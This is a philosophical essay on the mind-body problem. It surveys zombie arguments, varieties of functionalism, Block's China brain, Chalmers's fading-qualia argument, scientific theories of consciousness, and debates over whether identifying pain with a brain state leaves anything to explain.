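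The case against materialism depends less on zombies than their fame suggests. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers complains about critics who treat zombies as essential to his case, and says they are only one of his five arguments that physical truths do not entail truths about experience. The possibility of a physical duplicate who saw red where the original saw green would raise the same problem. Shoemaker rejects zombies but accepts duplicates of this kind, and Chalmers thinks accepting them is enough to refute materialism.

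The usual objection to inferring that something is possible because it is conceivable is that water is a counterexample. We can't rule out by reasoning alone that water is not H2O, and yet, if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that someone who conceives of water without H2O has a real possibility in mind but misdescribes it. There could be a planet whose lakes are filled with a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else, XYZ. If our own world turned out to be like that, we should say that water is XYZ. But given that our water is H2O, we should say that the other planet has no water, only something like it. Chalmers thinks that all of Kripke's examples work like this.

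The same test applies to the zombie world. It seems that someone couldn't have conceived of a possible world and misdescribed it as lacking experience, since a world where something merely seems to have experience from the inside is a world with experience. Chalmers thinks they could have misdescribed it as physically the same as ours only if it has the structure of our physics but lacks the hidden nature of our matter. He concludes that either materialism is false or experience depends on that hidden nature.

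Some materialists, like Dennett, reply that zombies are inconceivable once one thinks clearly about what experience is. A larger group in the PhilPapers survey thought zombies conceivable but not possible. They accept the explanatory gap but deny that it reveals anything about what exists. Stephen Yablo has suggested that the words people use to describe a zombie world may not describe any world, even a merely conceivable one.

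Chalmers objects that these materialists must believe in a kind of necessity found nowhere else. Water is necessarily H2O, but someone who knew all the underlying truths could deduce this. On the materialists' view, pain is necessarily C-fibre firing even though nobody could deduce that from anything. Elsewhere in science, principles that nobody can deduce from deeper ones are fundamental laws, and laws connect distinct things. He says that calling this principle an identity is "more akin to theft than to honest toil", because the main reason to do so is to save materialism.

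This criticism is too harsh. The causal argument does not assume materialism, and it gives a reason to identify pains with physical events even if nobody can see why the identity holds. Chalmers can still ask why the necessity of this identity is unlike every other necessity. The most common answer is that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences.

The philosopher Katalin Balog used zombies to object to the zombie argument against materialism. As Chalmers and Jackson report it, her point is that a zombie philosopher could reason in the same way, saying that it was conscious, that it could conceive of a physical duplicate without consciousness, and that materialism was therefore false. But a zombie world contains only physical things, so materialism would be true there. If the zombie's premises are true, then the reasoning is invalid, and it is also invalid when people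 use it. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the zombie's statement that it is conscious would be false, or neither true nor false. That blocks the objection, but the zombie has the same brain processes as its human twin and arrives at the same words by the same route, so they still have to explain how the twin knows something that the zombie gets wrong.

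## Can a functional account explain why anything is felt?

Functionalists do not have to explain how a person knows something that their zombie twin gets wrong, because they think such a twin is impossible. They hold that anything whose states play the same roles as a person's has the same experiences. If they are right, it seems that Kim's three steps explain why pain hurts as well as what effects it has. Whether the steps do explain this depends a good deal on which kind of functionalism one accepts.

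### From machine states to causal roles

Functionalism grew out of the failure of behaviourism. Logical behaviourists held that "Henry has a toothache" means that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. But a skilled actor can moan without pain, and someone in agony can keep still. This is because what people do also depends on their other mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains. For example, someone who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

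In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam borrowed a remedy from computing. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose behaviour follows from a table of instructions. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives the table for a machine that sells Coke at ten cents:

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a nickel (5 cents) | gives nothing, goes to S2 | gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
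| Receives a dime (10 cents) | gives a Coke, stays in S1 | gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

Loosely speaking, the machine wants a dime when it is in S1 and a nickel when it is in S2. Putnam thought that a much larger table, with probabilities instead of fixed outcomes, describes a person, and that pain is one of the states in it. The table does not specify what S1 is made of. Gears or relays would do equally well if they responded to the coins and to S2 in the right way. So a creature without C-fibres, like Levine's hydraulic aliens, could still be in pain. Functionalists regard this as their great advantage over identity theorists.

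However, a machine is in only one state of its table at a time, while a person can have a headache, want coffee and believe that it is Tuesday all at once. Most later functionalists dropped Putnam's model for this reason. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had meanwhile defined a mental state as a state of a person that is apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour and, in some cases, apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus. The American philosopher David Lewis made this into an argument. As Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, would put the case of pain:

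1. Pain is whatever fills a certain causal role (from the meaning of the word "pain").
2. C-fibre firing fills that role (from physiology).
3. So pain is C-fibre firing.

Other materialists had said that scientists would identify pain with a brain state because it made for a simpler theory. Lewis thought the identity would follow logically from what "pain" means and what scientists learned about the brain. He compares a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a bomb in the attic, that X fired through the French windows, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before and know only what the story tells them about their meaning. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, respectively, did exactly these things, it follows that X is Plum, and they don't need to propose this for the sake of simplicity. Kim's functional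 reduction follows the same pattern.

### A small theory of pain

Lewis suggested that words like "pain" mean what they would mean if someone had introduced them in the same way. Here the story is common-sense psychology, the mass of platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states lead to one another and to behaviour. To turn the platitudes into definitions, he adapted a technique from the English mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. Block shows how it works on a theory with four claims:

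1. Skin damage causes pain.
2. Pain causes worry.
3. Pain makes people say "ouch".
4. Worry makes people wrinkle their brows.

Replace the mental words, "pain" and "worry", with the variables x and y, and say that there are states that fit:

∃x∃y (skin damage causes x, and x causes y, and x makes people say "ouch", and y makes people wrinkle their brows)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". This sentence mentions injury, behaviour and causation, but nothing mental. One more clause yields a definition of pain:

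Anna is in pain if and only if ∃x∃y (all of the above, and Anna is in state x)

The method defines pain and worry together, by their places in a single pattern, so the definition of pain is not circular even though it refers to worry. If physiologists later found that skin damage makes Anna's C-fibres fire, and that this firing makes her say "ouch" and causes another brain process that wrinkles her brow, they could deduce that she is in pain whenever her C-fibres fire.

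Block points out that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way. The machine would satisfy the definition but feel nothing. Functionalists can answer that four platitudes are far too few. Lewis wanted to include all the platitudes about mental states, while requiring only that most be true, so that a few popular mistakes would not make the definition fail. But this answer assumes that some theory is rich enough that anything that satisfied it would have to feel pain, which critics doubt.

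Functionalists also disagree about what the word "pain" names. For Putnam, pain is the state of having some state or other that fills the role, so humans and aliens can be in the same state. For Lewis, pain is whatever state fills the role, which may be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in aliens. Lewis was therefore both an identity theorist and, in his analysis of mental words, a functionalist.

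### A definition or a discovery?

Armstrong and Lewis offered functionalism as an analysis of what mental words mean, whereas Putnam and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor offered it as an empirical hypothesis about what mental states are. In their version, called psychofunctionalism, the roles come from scientific psychology rather than common sense, so they can include processes that only experiments reveal, such as the decay of memory traces.

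Psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles of mental states from scientific psychology, distinguishes those states more finely than analytic functionalism does, but only analytic functionalism promises that physical truths entail mental ones a priori. If "pain" means whatever fills a certain role, then someone who knew all the truths of physics and understood the word could work out who was in pain, just as Chalmers and Jackson think they could work out where the water was. Levine's question of why C-fibre firing should hurt would then have an answer. If functionalism is instead an empirical hypothesis, nobody could deduce from physics that the role is pain. Psychofunctionalists would have to add that identity to the physical facts, and Levine could ask them why the role should hurt, as he asked identity theorists about C-fibres.

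Lewis called the analysis a working hypothesis and admitted that he had not tested it. The only evidence he offered was that many philosophers had found behaviourism at least plausible, which would make sense if the platitudes linking pain to behaviour were true by definition.

One objection to this analysis is that a person who describes a creature with all the right causes and effects but no feeling does not seem to contradict themselves, as someone describing a married bachelor would. Chalmers thinks such cases are plainly intelligible, and that this is enough to refute the analysis. Lewis could reply that some contradictions are hard to spot, just as the factors of Mersenne's number were hard to find. However, in the PhilPapers survey, the share who favoured functionalism about consciousness was about twice the share who thought zombies inconceivable. Different numbers of people answered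 the two questions, but it looks as if many functionalists do not believe that their theory is true by definition.

### Why pain makes people withdraw, report and learn

Functionalists have a good explanation of what pain does. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain produces a desire for it to stop. That desire, together with the belief that the stove is the cause, makes them pull their hand away. The explanation also covers exceptions, such as someone who holds on to a scalding dish because their desire not to drop it on a child is stronger. Behaviourists couldn't explain this because they had no other mental states to appeal to.

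People report pain because part of its role is to make them judge that they are in pain, and a patient who judges this and wants help will tell the doctor. They learn from pain because it leaves a memory that links, for example, a hot stove with something they want to avoid. A neuroscientist could describe the mechanism behind each step, and Levine would accept all of it.

Katalin Farkas thinks functionalists can go further and explain why pain feels as it does. In *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, she agrees with Levine that C-fibre firing doesn't fit one feeling better than another, but argues that the role of pain does fit its feel, because pain feels unpleasant and unpleasantness is a reason for avoidance. It would be strange if a mildly pleasant tickle made people pull their hands away from hot stoves.

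This seems right about pain. It probably works less well for colours, since it's hard to see what about the look of orange makes it suitable for distinguishing oranges from lemons. Farkas also uses the feeling to explain the role, rather than the reverse, and explaining avoidance by unpleasantness assumes that something feels unpleasant. She claims to explain only why a state feels the way it does, not why it feels like anything at all.

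### The China brain

Block's best-known objection uses an imagined system that has all the right functional roles but apparently no feelings. The system is a body that looks human from the outside. Inside its head, signals from the sense organs switch on a bank of lights, a set of buttons works the muscles, and a crowd of little men watch a card on the wall. Each man has one job, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to "M" whenever the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on. Together, the men carry out a machine table that describes an actual person.

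Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, then about a billion people. Each citizen gets a two-way radio, satellites display the card, and for an hour the whole country controls an artificial body. The short duration would not matter, even if the body sat still for the whole hour, because a table covers what a system *would* do on receiving other inputs. Block does not think the system's slowness matters either, since people might one day meet intelligent beings with whom they could communicate only by time-lapse photography.

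If pain is just a state in a machine table, this system is in pain whenever the person would be. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the system, so he doubts that pain is a functional state. He calls this the absent qualia argument.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain consists of parts that each have a suitable machine table of their own. A swarm of bees, for example, could not then count as a single creature in pain. Block thinks this excludes too much. He imagines a region of space where tiny people fly ships that behave exactly like electrons, protons and other particles. A settler there would eat and breathe this imitation matter until her body was mostly made of it. Block thinks that she would still feel pain, and so that having people among one's parts does not by itself rule out pain.

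Some functionalists accept that the China brain would have experiences and distrust the intuition that it would not. In the textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a clever, microbe-sized creature travelling through a human brain. It would see widely spaced objects sending each other simple signals, and its philosophers might insist that there could be no intelligence there. They would be wrong, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think people make the same mistake about the China brain. The creature is in much the same position as the visitor to Leibniz's mill. However, the chapter is mainly about whether the system has beliefs and intelligence, and the two leave the question of feeling for later.

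Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned the size of the population. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports their estimate that an adequate simulation would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men, far too many for anyone to have a useful intuition about. This is a problem for Block's original version, in which each man handles one square of the table. It is less of a problem for the version that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss, in which each citizen stands in for one neuron. That version would need about a hundred billion people, which is more than live in China but still imaginable.

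Block has a good answer to the objection that brains also seem unlikely to have feelings. People know from their own case that brains have experiences, but they have no such knowledge about a country linked by radio. The body's screams are not much evidence of feeling either, because the best explanation of them is that someone built the system to copy human screams. Block concludes that one should reject a theory with an absurd consequence unless there is independent reason to believe that consequence. This standard seems fair, and it does not require intuitions about strange cases to be infallible.

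### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis took a middle course in his 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". He imagined a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his mind to mathematics, and who doesn't want to be rid of it. He also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as humans do, but whose pain consists of fluid inflating small cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted to allow that both are in pain, though the madman's brain state lacks the causes and effects it has in other people, and the Martian's state has those causes and effects but is physically unlike ours.

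Lewis's solution was that someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the role of pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his state fills that role in most humans, and the Martian is in pain because his state fills it in most Martians. Which population is appropriate depends on several considerations, including whether the individual belongs to it, whether he is unusual in it, and whether it is a natural kind like a species.

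On this view it's unclear whether the China brain is in pain. If the system counts as its own kind, it is in pain, because its states fill the roles. If the relevant population is human beings, it isn't, because something else fills the roles in them. The view also oddly implies that whether someone is in pain depends on other people. If everyone but the madman and a few others like him died, his state might stop being pain without anything changing inside him.

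Lewis denies that he has left out how pain feels. He argues that being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of what it is like to be in it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, considers the reply that a person who has never tasted Vegemite lacks information about its taste that no lesson in physiology could provide. He says that materialists must not accept that such information exists, because "That would be defeat." On his view, the person lacks abilities instead, such as recognising the taste or predicting whether they would want a second helping.

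The reply is consistent, but it assumes that "pain" means what Lewis thinks it means. Anyone who doubts his analysis will think he is changing the subject when he claims to have been discussing feelings all along. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block adds an objection that doesn't depend on what words mean. If a human and a Martian are both in pain and their pains feel alike, a materialist should be able to say what physical similarity makes them feel alike. Lewis explains why a state in each of them counts as "pain", but that doesn't seem to explain why the two pains feel alike.

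### The inverted spectrum

Suppose that strawberries look to Anna the way grass looks to Ben, and the other way round, with all the other colours swapped to match. Both learned to call strawberries red. They sort paint samples into the same piles and agree that orange lies between red and yellow, even though their experiences differ. Locke described a case like this in the seventeenth century. If such a case is possible, a state's functional role does not determine how it feels, even if it determines that there is some feeling.

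Functionalists often identify a colour experience by its place in a "quality space", a map of which shades people judge to be more or less alike. The inverted-spectrum story directly challenges this, because swapping colour experiences in a way that preserves all the likenesses would leave every judgement unchanged. The map of human colours is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for instance, so someone whose experiences of the two were swapped would make odd judgements about lightness. But the objection requires only that a creature with a more symmetrical map be possible.

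Lewis held that when Ben looks at grass, he sees red in one sense, because he is in the state that fills the role of seeing red in most people, and sees green in another, equally good sense, because of the role this state plays in him. This will not satisfy someone who thinks there is a single fact about how grass looks to Ben. Functionalists may be more comfortable with Shoemaker's position, which allows inverted spectra but not zombies. On his view, a functional account could explain why a state feels like anything at all without explaining why it feels the particular way it does.

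### Replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers, who rejects materialism, has given the most influential argument that functional organisation is what matters for experience. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain to fix all their behaviour, has exactly the same kind of experiences. Two systems have the same organisation if they can be divided into corresponding parts that have the same number of possible states and influence one another in the same way.

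Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons could share someone's organisation and feel nothing. Now imagine replacing that person's neurons with chips one at a time, where each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. The person at the start is enjoying a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, hearing a noisy crowd and feeling a throbbing headache, while the robot at the end, by supposition, experiences nothing.

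All this experience might vanish at a single step, so that someone could switch it on and off by exchanging one neuron. Chalmers says that this would need a sudden jump in the basic laws of nature unlike any that physicists have found. If it fades instead, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and has the mildest twinge in his head. But Joe has the same organisation as the person at the start, so he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He is rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that the experiences do not fade.

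The philosopher John Searle suggested that Joe might know he was going blind, yet hear his own voice, out of his control, describing a red object. Chalmers answers that a belief must make some difference to how a system works, and Joe works exactly as before, so nothing in him could be horror at going blind.

Some people are wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who deny that they are blind. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's good objection that Joe's introspection is misfiring so badly that it is natural to call him impaired too. If Chalmers insists that nobody with a normal functional organisation can be impaired, he assumes what he set out to prove. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's argument has a weakness here, but expects someone to repair it.

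Mogensen replies that Joe might have neither faded experiences nor clearly vivid ones. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the pattern has to occur in a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear that the thing it occurs in counts as a brain. So in the middle cases there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. Experience doesn't fade, and it doesn't vanish at any particular neuron, just as no particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not. On this view it may be indeterminate whether there is anything it is like to be Joe, which many people will find as strange as Joe being mistaken. Mogensen describes his assumptions as controversial.

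Chalmers argues separately against inverted spectra, because someone whose colours were swapped would not be badly wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. If a silicon copy of someone saw blue where the original saw red, replacing the brain a tenth at a time would at some point have to produce a noticeable difference between two neighbouring cases, since ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue. Two systems would then differ in only one circuit, silicon in one and neural in the other, and yet have noticeably different experiences. Suppose surgeons install the silicon circuit in the person with the neural one, as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on the desk changes between red and blue while the person looks straight at it. Since the person's functional organisation never changes, they notice nothing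 and carry on talking.

Chalmers thought it absurd that experiences could "dance" like this unnoticed, and at first considered this the stronger argument. According to Mogensen, he has since changed his mind. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks that introspection could well miss such a change. This is plausible, since people often overlook large changes in a picture if the screen flickers at the right moment. But a person who stares at an apple and tries to detect a change in its colour is more likely to notice one.

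### A law without a reason

Block asked for a reason to believe functionalism, and despite these doubts, the fading qualia argument gives one. Chalmers extends it to the China brain by imagining each neuron replaced with a small person who does the same job. Anyone who accepts the argument about chips should therefore accept that a population organised well enough would, as a whole, feel things.

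But the argument doesn't explain why organisation brings experience with it. Chalmers distinguishes the *strength* of the laws linking physical systems to experience (whether they could have been otherwise) from their *shape* (which physical properties matter). His argument is only about their shape. He allows that Joe's predicament is logically possible and claims only that it does not happen in a world with our laws. That claim is compatible with a separate psychophysical law as basic as the law of gravity. Chalmers calls this position a kind of "nonreductive functionalism".

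Materialists can accept the same principle and say that having the right organisation just is having the experience, so the thought experiment favours neither side. The principle also covers only systems that match, in great detail, one already known to be conscious, so it implies nothing about which *other* kinds of organisation produce experience. As Mogensen notes, it would be true even if only neurons and their supporting cells could match a brain closely enough.

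### Functionalist theories in science

Scientists who study consciousness have tried to say which organisation matters. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work unconsciously. Being conscious of something consists in information about it being selected over competing information and sent to all of these processes at once, which makes it available for memory, speech and planning. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed the theory by looking for the corresponding brain activity, which he describes as "a coherent brain-scale assembly" of neurons. Mogensen points out that Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of it should not be conscious.

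Dehaene claims to deal with the question of why there is any experience by predicting that the hard problem will disappear as people get used to what neuroscientists and computer modellers can explain. He compares it with vitalism, as Dennett does, and Chalmers's objection to that analogy applies here too. A workspace explains very well why people can report and reason about what they see, but Block has long argued that a state's availability for these uses is different from its being felt.

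The American philosopher David Rosenthal defends a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the person in it has a suitable thought that they are in it. On this view, a pain without such a thought would be unfelt. Rosenthal claims to explain why there is something it is like to be in some states and not others. He argues that treating consciousness as a built-in feature of mental states makes it inexplicable, whereas a relation between two states, neither conscious on its own, can be explained. He separately explains why each state feels as it does by its place in a quality space.

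Rosenthal's theory tries to answer the harder question. An obvious objection is that having a thought about a stone does not make the stone conscious, and it isn't clear why a thought about an unfelt state should make that state felt. Rosenthal can reply that what it is like to be in a state is just how one's mental life appears to one, and that the thought supplies this appearance. This reply works if "appears" means "is represented", but if it means "feels", Chalmers can object as he does to other appeals to representation.

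In his attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to help control it. The model leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, and represents attention as an intangible power to grasp things. On this theory, people who say that they have an inner experience of an apple are reporting the contents of the model. Graziano thinks that the brain produces no feeling over and above its processing, so he explains instead why people are so certain that it does. This brings him close to illusionists, who say that phenomenal properties only seem to exist.

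Several scientists and philosophers who compare such theories set this question aside. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, separate the hard problem of what consciousness is from the "mapping problem" of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences, and address only the second. They exclude only views that deny there is any mapping to discover, so dualists and materialists can both use their framework. The mapping is also far from settled. In their illustrative calculations for current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on which level of organisation one thinks is critical, from outward behaviour down to the causal structure of the hardware and beyond, as on how one reads the evidence about the models.

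## If pain is a brain state, is anything left to explain?

Researchers who ask which kinds of organisation go with which experiences often set aside the question of why they go together. Identity theorists think this question may not need an answer. If pain is identical to a certain brain process, there are not two things whose connection needs explaining.

### Place, Smart and the packing case

The modern identity theory dates from the 1950s, when behaviourism had largely replaced dualism. Place (1956), in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, accepted behaviourism for beliefs and desires, but thought it left an "intractable residue" of concepts, such as sensation and mental imagery, that required some account of inner processes. He proposed that these inner processes were brain processes.

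Many philosophers thought they could refute the claim that consciousness is a brain process by pointing out that "consciousness" and "brain process" do not mean the same thing. Place replied that they had confused two uses of "is". In "a square is an equilateral rectangle", the word introduces a definition. In "his table is an old packing case", it describes what the table is made of, which nobody could learn from the meaning of "table". Place meant his claim in the second sense. He argued only that it was a reasonable scientific hypothesis that logic alone could not rule out.

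The comparison is imperfect because nobody finds neurons by attending more closely to a pain, whereas anyone can look at the table and see the packing case, or walk into a cloud and find the droplets. Place therefore proposed instead that we can identify an experience with a brain process if the process explains what people observe when they look inward, much as physicists identify lightning with an electrical discharge because the discharge explains the flash. Levine would object that an explanation of why people *report* pain might still not explain why it hurts.

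Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, considers someone who reports a blurry after-image, yellowish at the edge and orange in the middle. Smart thought this person was reporting something real, not merely expressing a temptation to say that there is a patch of light on the wall, but he wanted to avoid the conclusion that it was "irreducibly psychical". According to Speaks (2006), in *Smart's defense of the identity theory*, Smart objected that irreducible sensations would needlessly add to the number of things in the world, and that the laws connecting them to the brain would be "nomological danglers", which support nothing else in science.

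Smart identifies the brain process with the *experience of having* the after-image, and he says this experience is not orange. This is his answer to the obvious objection that the after-image is orange and nothing in the brain is. Place had made a similar point. He thought people were wrong to assume that when something looks green to them, there must be a green thing on some private inner screen. He called this mistake the phenomenological fallacy.

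### Max Black's objection

Smart credits the philosopher Max Black with the most troublesome objection to his view. Even if a sensation is a brain process, we still have to recognise it as a sensation, and we seem to do so by its feel, a property that brain scientists never mention. So a single process may have two kinds of property, one of them non-physical.

Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, considers this one of the major arguments for dualism. His version goes roughly like this:

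1. Nobody could discover by reasoning alone that pain is, say, a certain oscillation in the brain. So "pain" and "oscillation" express different concepts.
2. If two concepts pick out the same thing, they do so by different properties of it. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" pick out Venus by when it appears.
3. The concept of pain picks out pain by some property M, which seems to be how pain feels.
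4. If M is not physical, materialism is false. If M is physical, then "M is such-and-such a brain property" is another empirical identity, and the same question arises about how we pick out M.

Smart tried to block this argument at step 3 with a "topic-neutral" analysis. On his view, someone who reports an after-image is saying roughly, "Something is going on in me that is like what goes on when I really see an orange in good light." This leaves open whether what is going on is physical, just as someone who hears a noise in the attic can report that something is up there without saying whether it is a mouse or a ghost.

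But in what respect is it *like* seeing an orange? If the answer is that it feels similar, Smart has brought back the property he wanted to avoid. If the answer is that it has similar causes and effects, his analysis has become a functional one, like Lewis's. Block describes a dilemma that the philosopher Stephen White developed from this problem. A materialist who gives a topic-neutral analysis must hold that the concept of pain is only the concept of a causal role, and anyone who thinks there is more to it must become a dualist. White first used the argument to support the functional analysis, and later to support dualism.

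Step 2 seems easier to doubt. Block discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which an English speaker learns the French word *chat* from a forgetful teacher, who later teaches it to him again. The student concludes that there are two kinds of animal called *chat*, though he associates the same description with both. He would learn something new if told that they are the same kind. He has two concepts of cats, but it isn't obvious that each picks them out by a different property. Block thinks there may be no correct answer about whether they do. Block's own solution to Black's objection is that M can be both mental and physical, or that we may pick out our experiences directly, without using any further property. Whether this works depends on what our concepts of our own experiences are like.

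### Octopuses

The objection that did most to make the identity theory unpopular concerns other species. In the 1960s Putnam pointed out that if pain is a particular physical state, then every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state, whether it is a mammal, a reptile, an octopus or an alien. If an octopus can be in pain without C-fibres, then pain is not C-fibre firing. Philosophers call pain *multiply realisable*, meaning that different physical states can fill its role in different creatures.

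One answer is to make the identities narrower, so that pain in humans is one brain state and pain in octopuses is another. This is close to Lewis's view and faces the problem Block raised for it. If the two pains feel alike, a defender of the view has to say what makes them alike.

Another answer, which the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale gave in 1999, is that Putnam's argument compares mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If "pain" is a broad enough category to cover a person and an octopus, we should use an equally broad category for their nervous systems, and neuroscientists regularly treat brain areas in different species as the same kind. At a finer grain the brains differ, but perhaps the pains do too. This seems reasonable for animals related to us, but it doesn't cover Levine's hydraulic aliens. Those aliens are hypothetical, though, and an identity theorist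 could deny that they feel pain.

Papineau (2011), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, gives a more general answer. If different physical states all realise pain, then pain must have some nature that explains why they do. It might be the property of having some state or other that plays a certain causal role. It might be a general physical property that comes in several specific forms, as red comes in scarlet and crimson. Or it might be the property of being in one of a list of physical states. Whichever it is, Papineau can identify pain with that property rather than with one of the specific states.

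So multiple realisability counts against particular identities, like the one with C-fibre firing, more than against identifying pain with something physical. But broader identities have their own problems. If pain is the property of having some state that plays the role of pain, the identity theory becomes functionalism, except that its defenders have to discover the identity empirically. If pain is instead a general physical property, they have to explain what neurons and hydraulic valves have in common.

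### Why is Mark Twain Samuel Clemens?

Block and Stalnaker (1999) imagine two groups of historians in the distant future, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens. When they compare notes, they are amazed to find that the two men were born on the same day, lived in the same places and died at the same moment. The explanation is that Twain was Clemens. If a historian then asks why Twain was Clemens, one could explain why he took a pen name, or how we know that the two were the same man, but beyond that there seems to be nothing to explain.

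Identity theorists say the same about pain. They accept that it is reasonable to ask why people are in pain whenever their C-fibres fire, and answer that pain is C-fibre firing, but they think it is unreasonable to then ask why pain is C-fibre firing. Kim made this argument in 1966, in a passage quoted by Morris (2011) in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*. Kim wrote that correlations need explaining, but that it is "nonsense" to ask why Cicero is Tully (two names for the same Roman orator), why water is H2O or why pain is a brain state.

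Papineau uses this point against the usual account of the explanatory gap, on which pain seems mysterious because we can't deduce facts about pain from physical facts. Many identities can't be deduced from physics, yet don't seem mysterious. "Today is Tuesday" is one, since no physical description of the world includes which day is today. Papineau then considers four candidates for what we could explain if we could deduce that pain is C-fibre firing, but can't explain if we have to accept this identity on ordinary evidence.

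If pain is a brain state, the obvious candidate for something left to explain is the identity itself. Papineau says that identities need no explanation because they are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise.

We can explain why someone should believe that pain is C-fibre firing, because we can have ordinary evidence for it. We might observe that the two occur together, or that both follow injury and lead to avoidance. Similarly, water and H2O both expand when they freeze, which is good evidence that they are the same, even though people learned that water expands by watching it rather than by reflecting on their concept of water.

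The third candidate applies if C-fibre firing realises pain without being identical to it. We would then want to know why it realises pain. Suppose we find out that pain is the state of having some state that results from damage and leads to avoidance. We can then explain why C-fibre firing realises pain by showing that it plays this role. The explanation works equally well whether we learned what pain is by analysing the concept or by experiment.

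The only thing left to explain is how pain behaves, such as its tendency to make people pull their hands away. If pain is C-fibre firing, and C-fibre firing makes people pull their hands away, that explains why pain does.

Papineau concludes that the identity leaves no fact unexplained. He thinks the remaining difficulty is that people find it very hard to believe.

The search is useful because it makes anyone who believes in a gap say what is missing. But Levine would say that it leaves out his question of why C-fibre firing feels *like that* and not like a tickle. Papineau has to treat this question as a version of the first candidate. If the feeling is the firing, asking why the firing has that feeling is asking why something is itself. This reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on the claim that identities never need explaining.

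### Gappy identities

Levine agrees with more of this than one might expect. In his book *Purple Haze* (2001), which Morris quotes, he writes that "things are what they are; there is no sense in explaining that". He thinks that people who seem to want an explanation of a true identity may really want evidence for it, or may be wondering how one thing can have two very different properties. For example, someone who meets a grown man he last saw as a small boy may marvel that this is the same person, but he is puzzled by how one person could have been so small and then so large. Similarly, someone may wonder how a liquid that looks smooth can be a collection of molecules, and chemistry answers by explaining why the collection looks smooth.

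Levine says that the identity of pain with C-fibre firing is different. He calls it "gappy" because we can still sensibly ask how it could be true, however much evidence we have for it. In *Mary Meets Molyneux*, Macdonald (2004) says that if someone knew all the chemistry and still asked how water could be H2O, we would think they had failed to understand the explanation or the claim. We don't think this of someone who keeps asking how soggy grey matter could be an experience of red. Macdonald notes that physicalists generally agree that identities between experiences and brain states at least *appear* gappy.

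Levine thinks that if the question still makes sense, then, judging by the other cases, we are probably asking how two distinct properties go together. In that case, the feel of pain is not the same property as C-fibre firing. He does not say that this proves materialism false, but he does say that materialists have not met the challenge.

Whether this begs the question depends on what "gappy" means. If it means that the question still seems to make sense to people who know the evidence, then calling the identity gappy is an observation that most materialists accept. If it means that there really is something left to explain, then calling the identity gappy amounts to saying that there are two properties, which is what Levine was supposed to show. Moving from the first meaning to the second requires the premise that questions that keep seeming to make sense usually do. That is a plausible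 rule of thumb, but it could fail if people think about their own experiences in some unusual way.

Chalmers raises a related worry in *Joe Levine's Purple Haze*, a set of slides on the book. Levine came to think that concepts and logic alone rule out neither zombies nor a physical copy of our world that has no water. Adding "water is H2O" to the physical truths excludes the waterless copy, and adding "pain is C-fibre firing" excludes the zombies. The only difference Levine can point to is that the pain identity is gappy. Chalmers thinks this relies heavily on the notion of a gappy identity and may get things the wrong way round. Many people have argued from the conceivability of zombies to an explanatory gap, and they can't do this if "conceivable" already depends on there being a gap.

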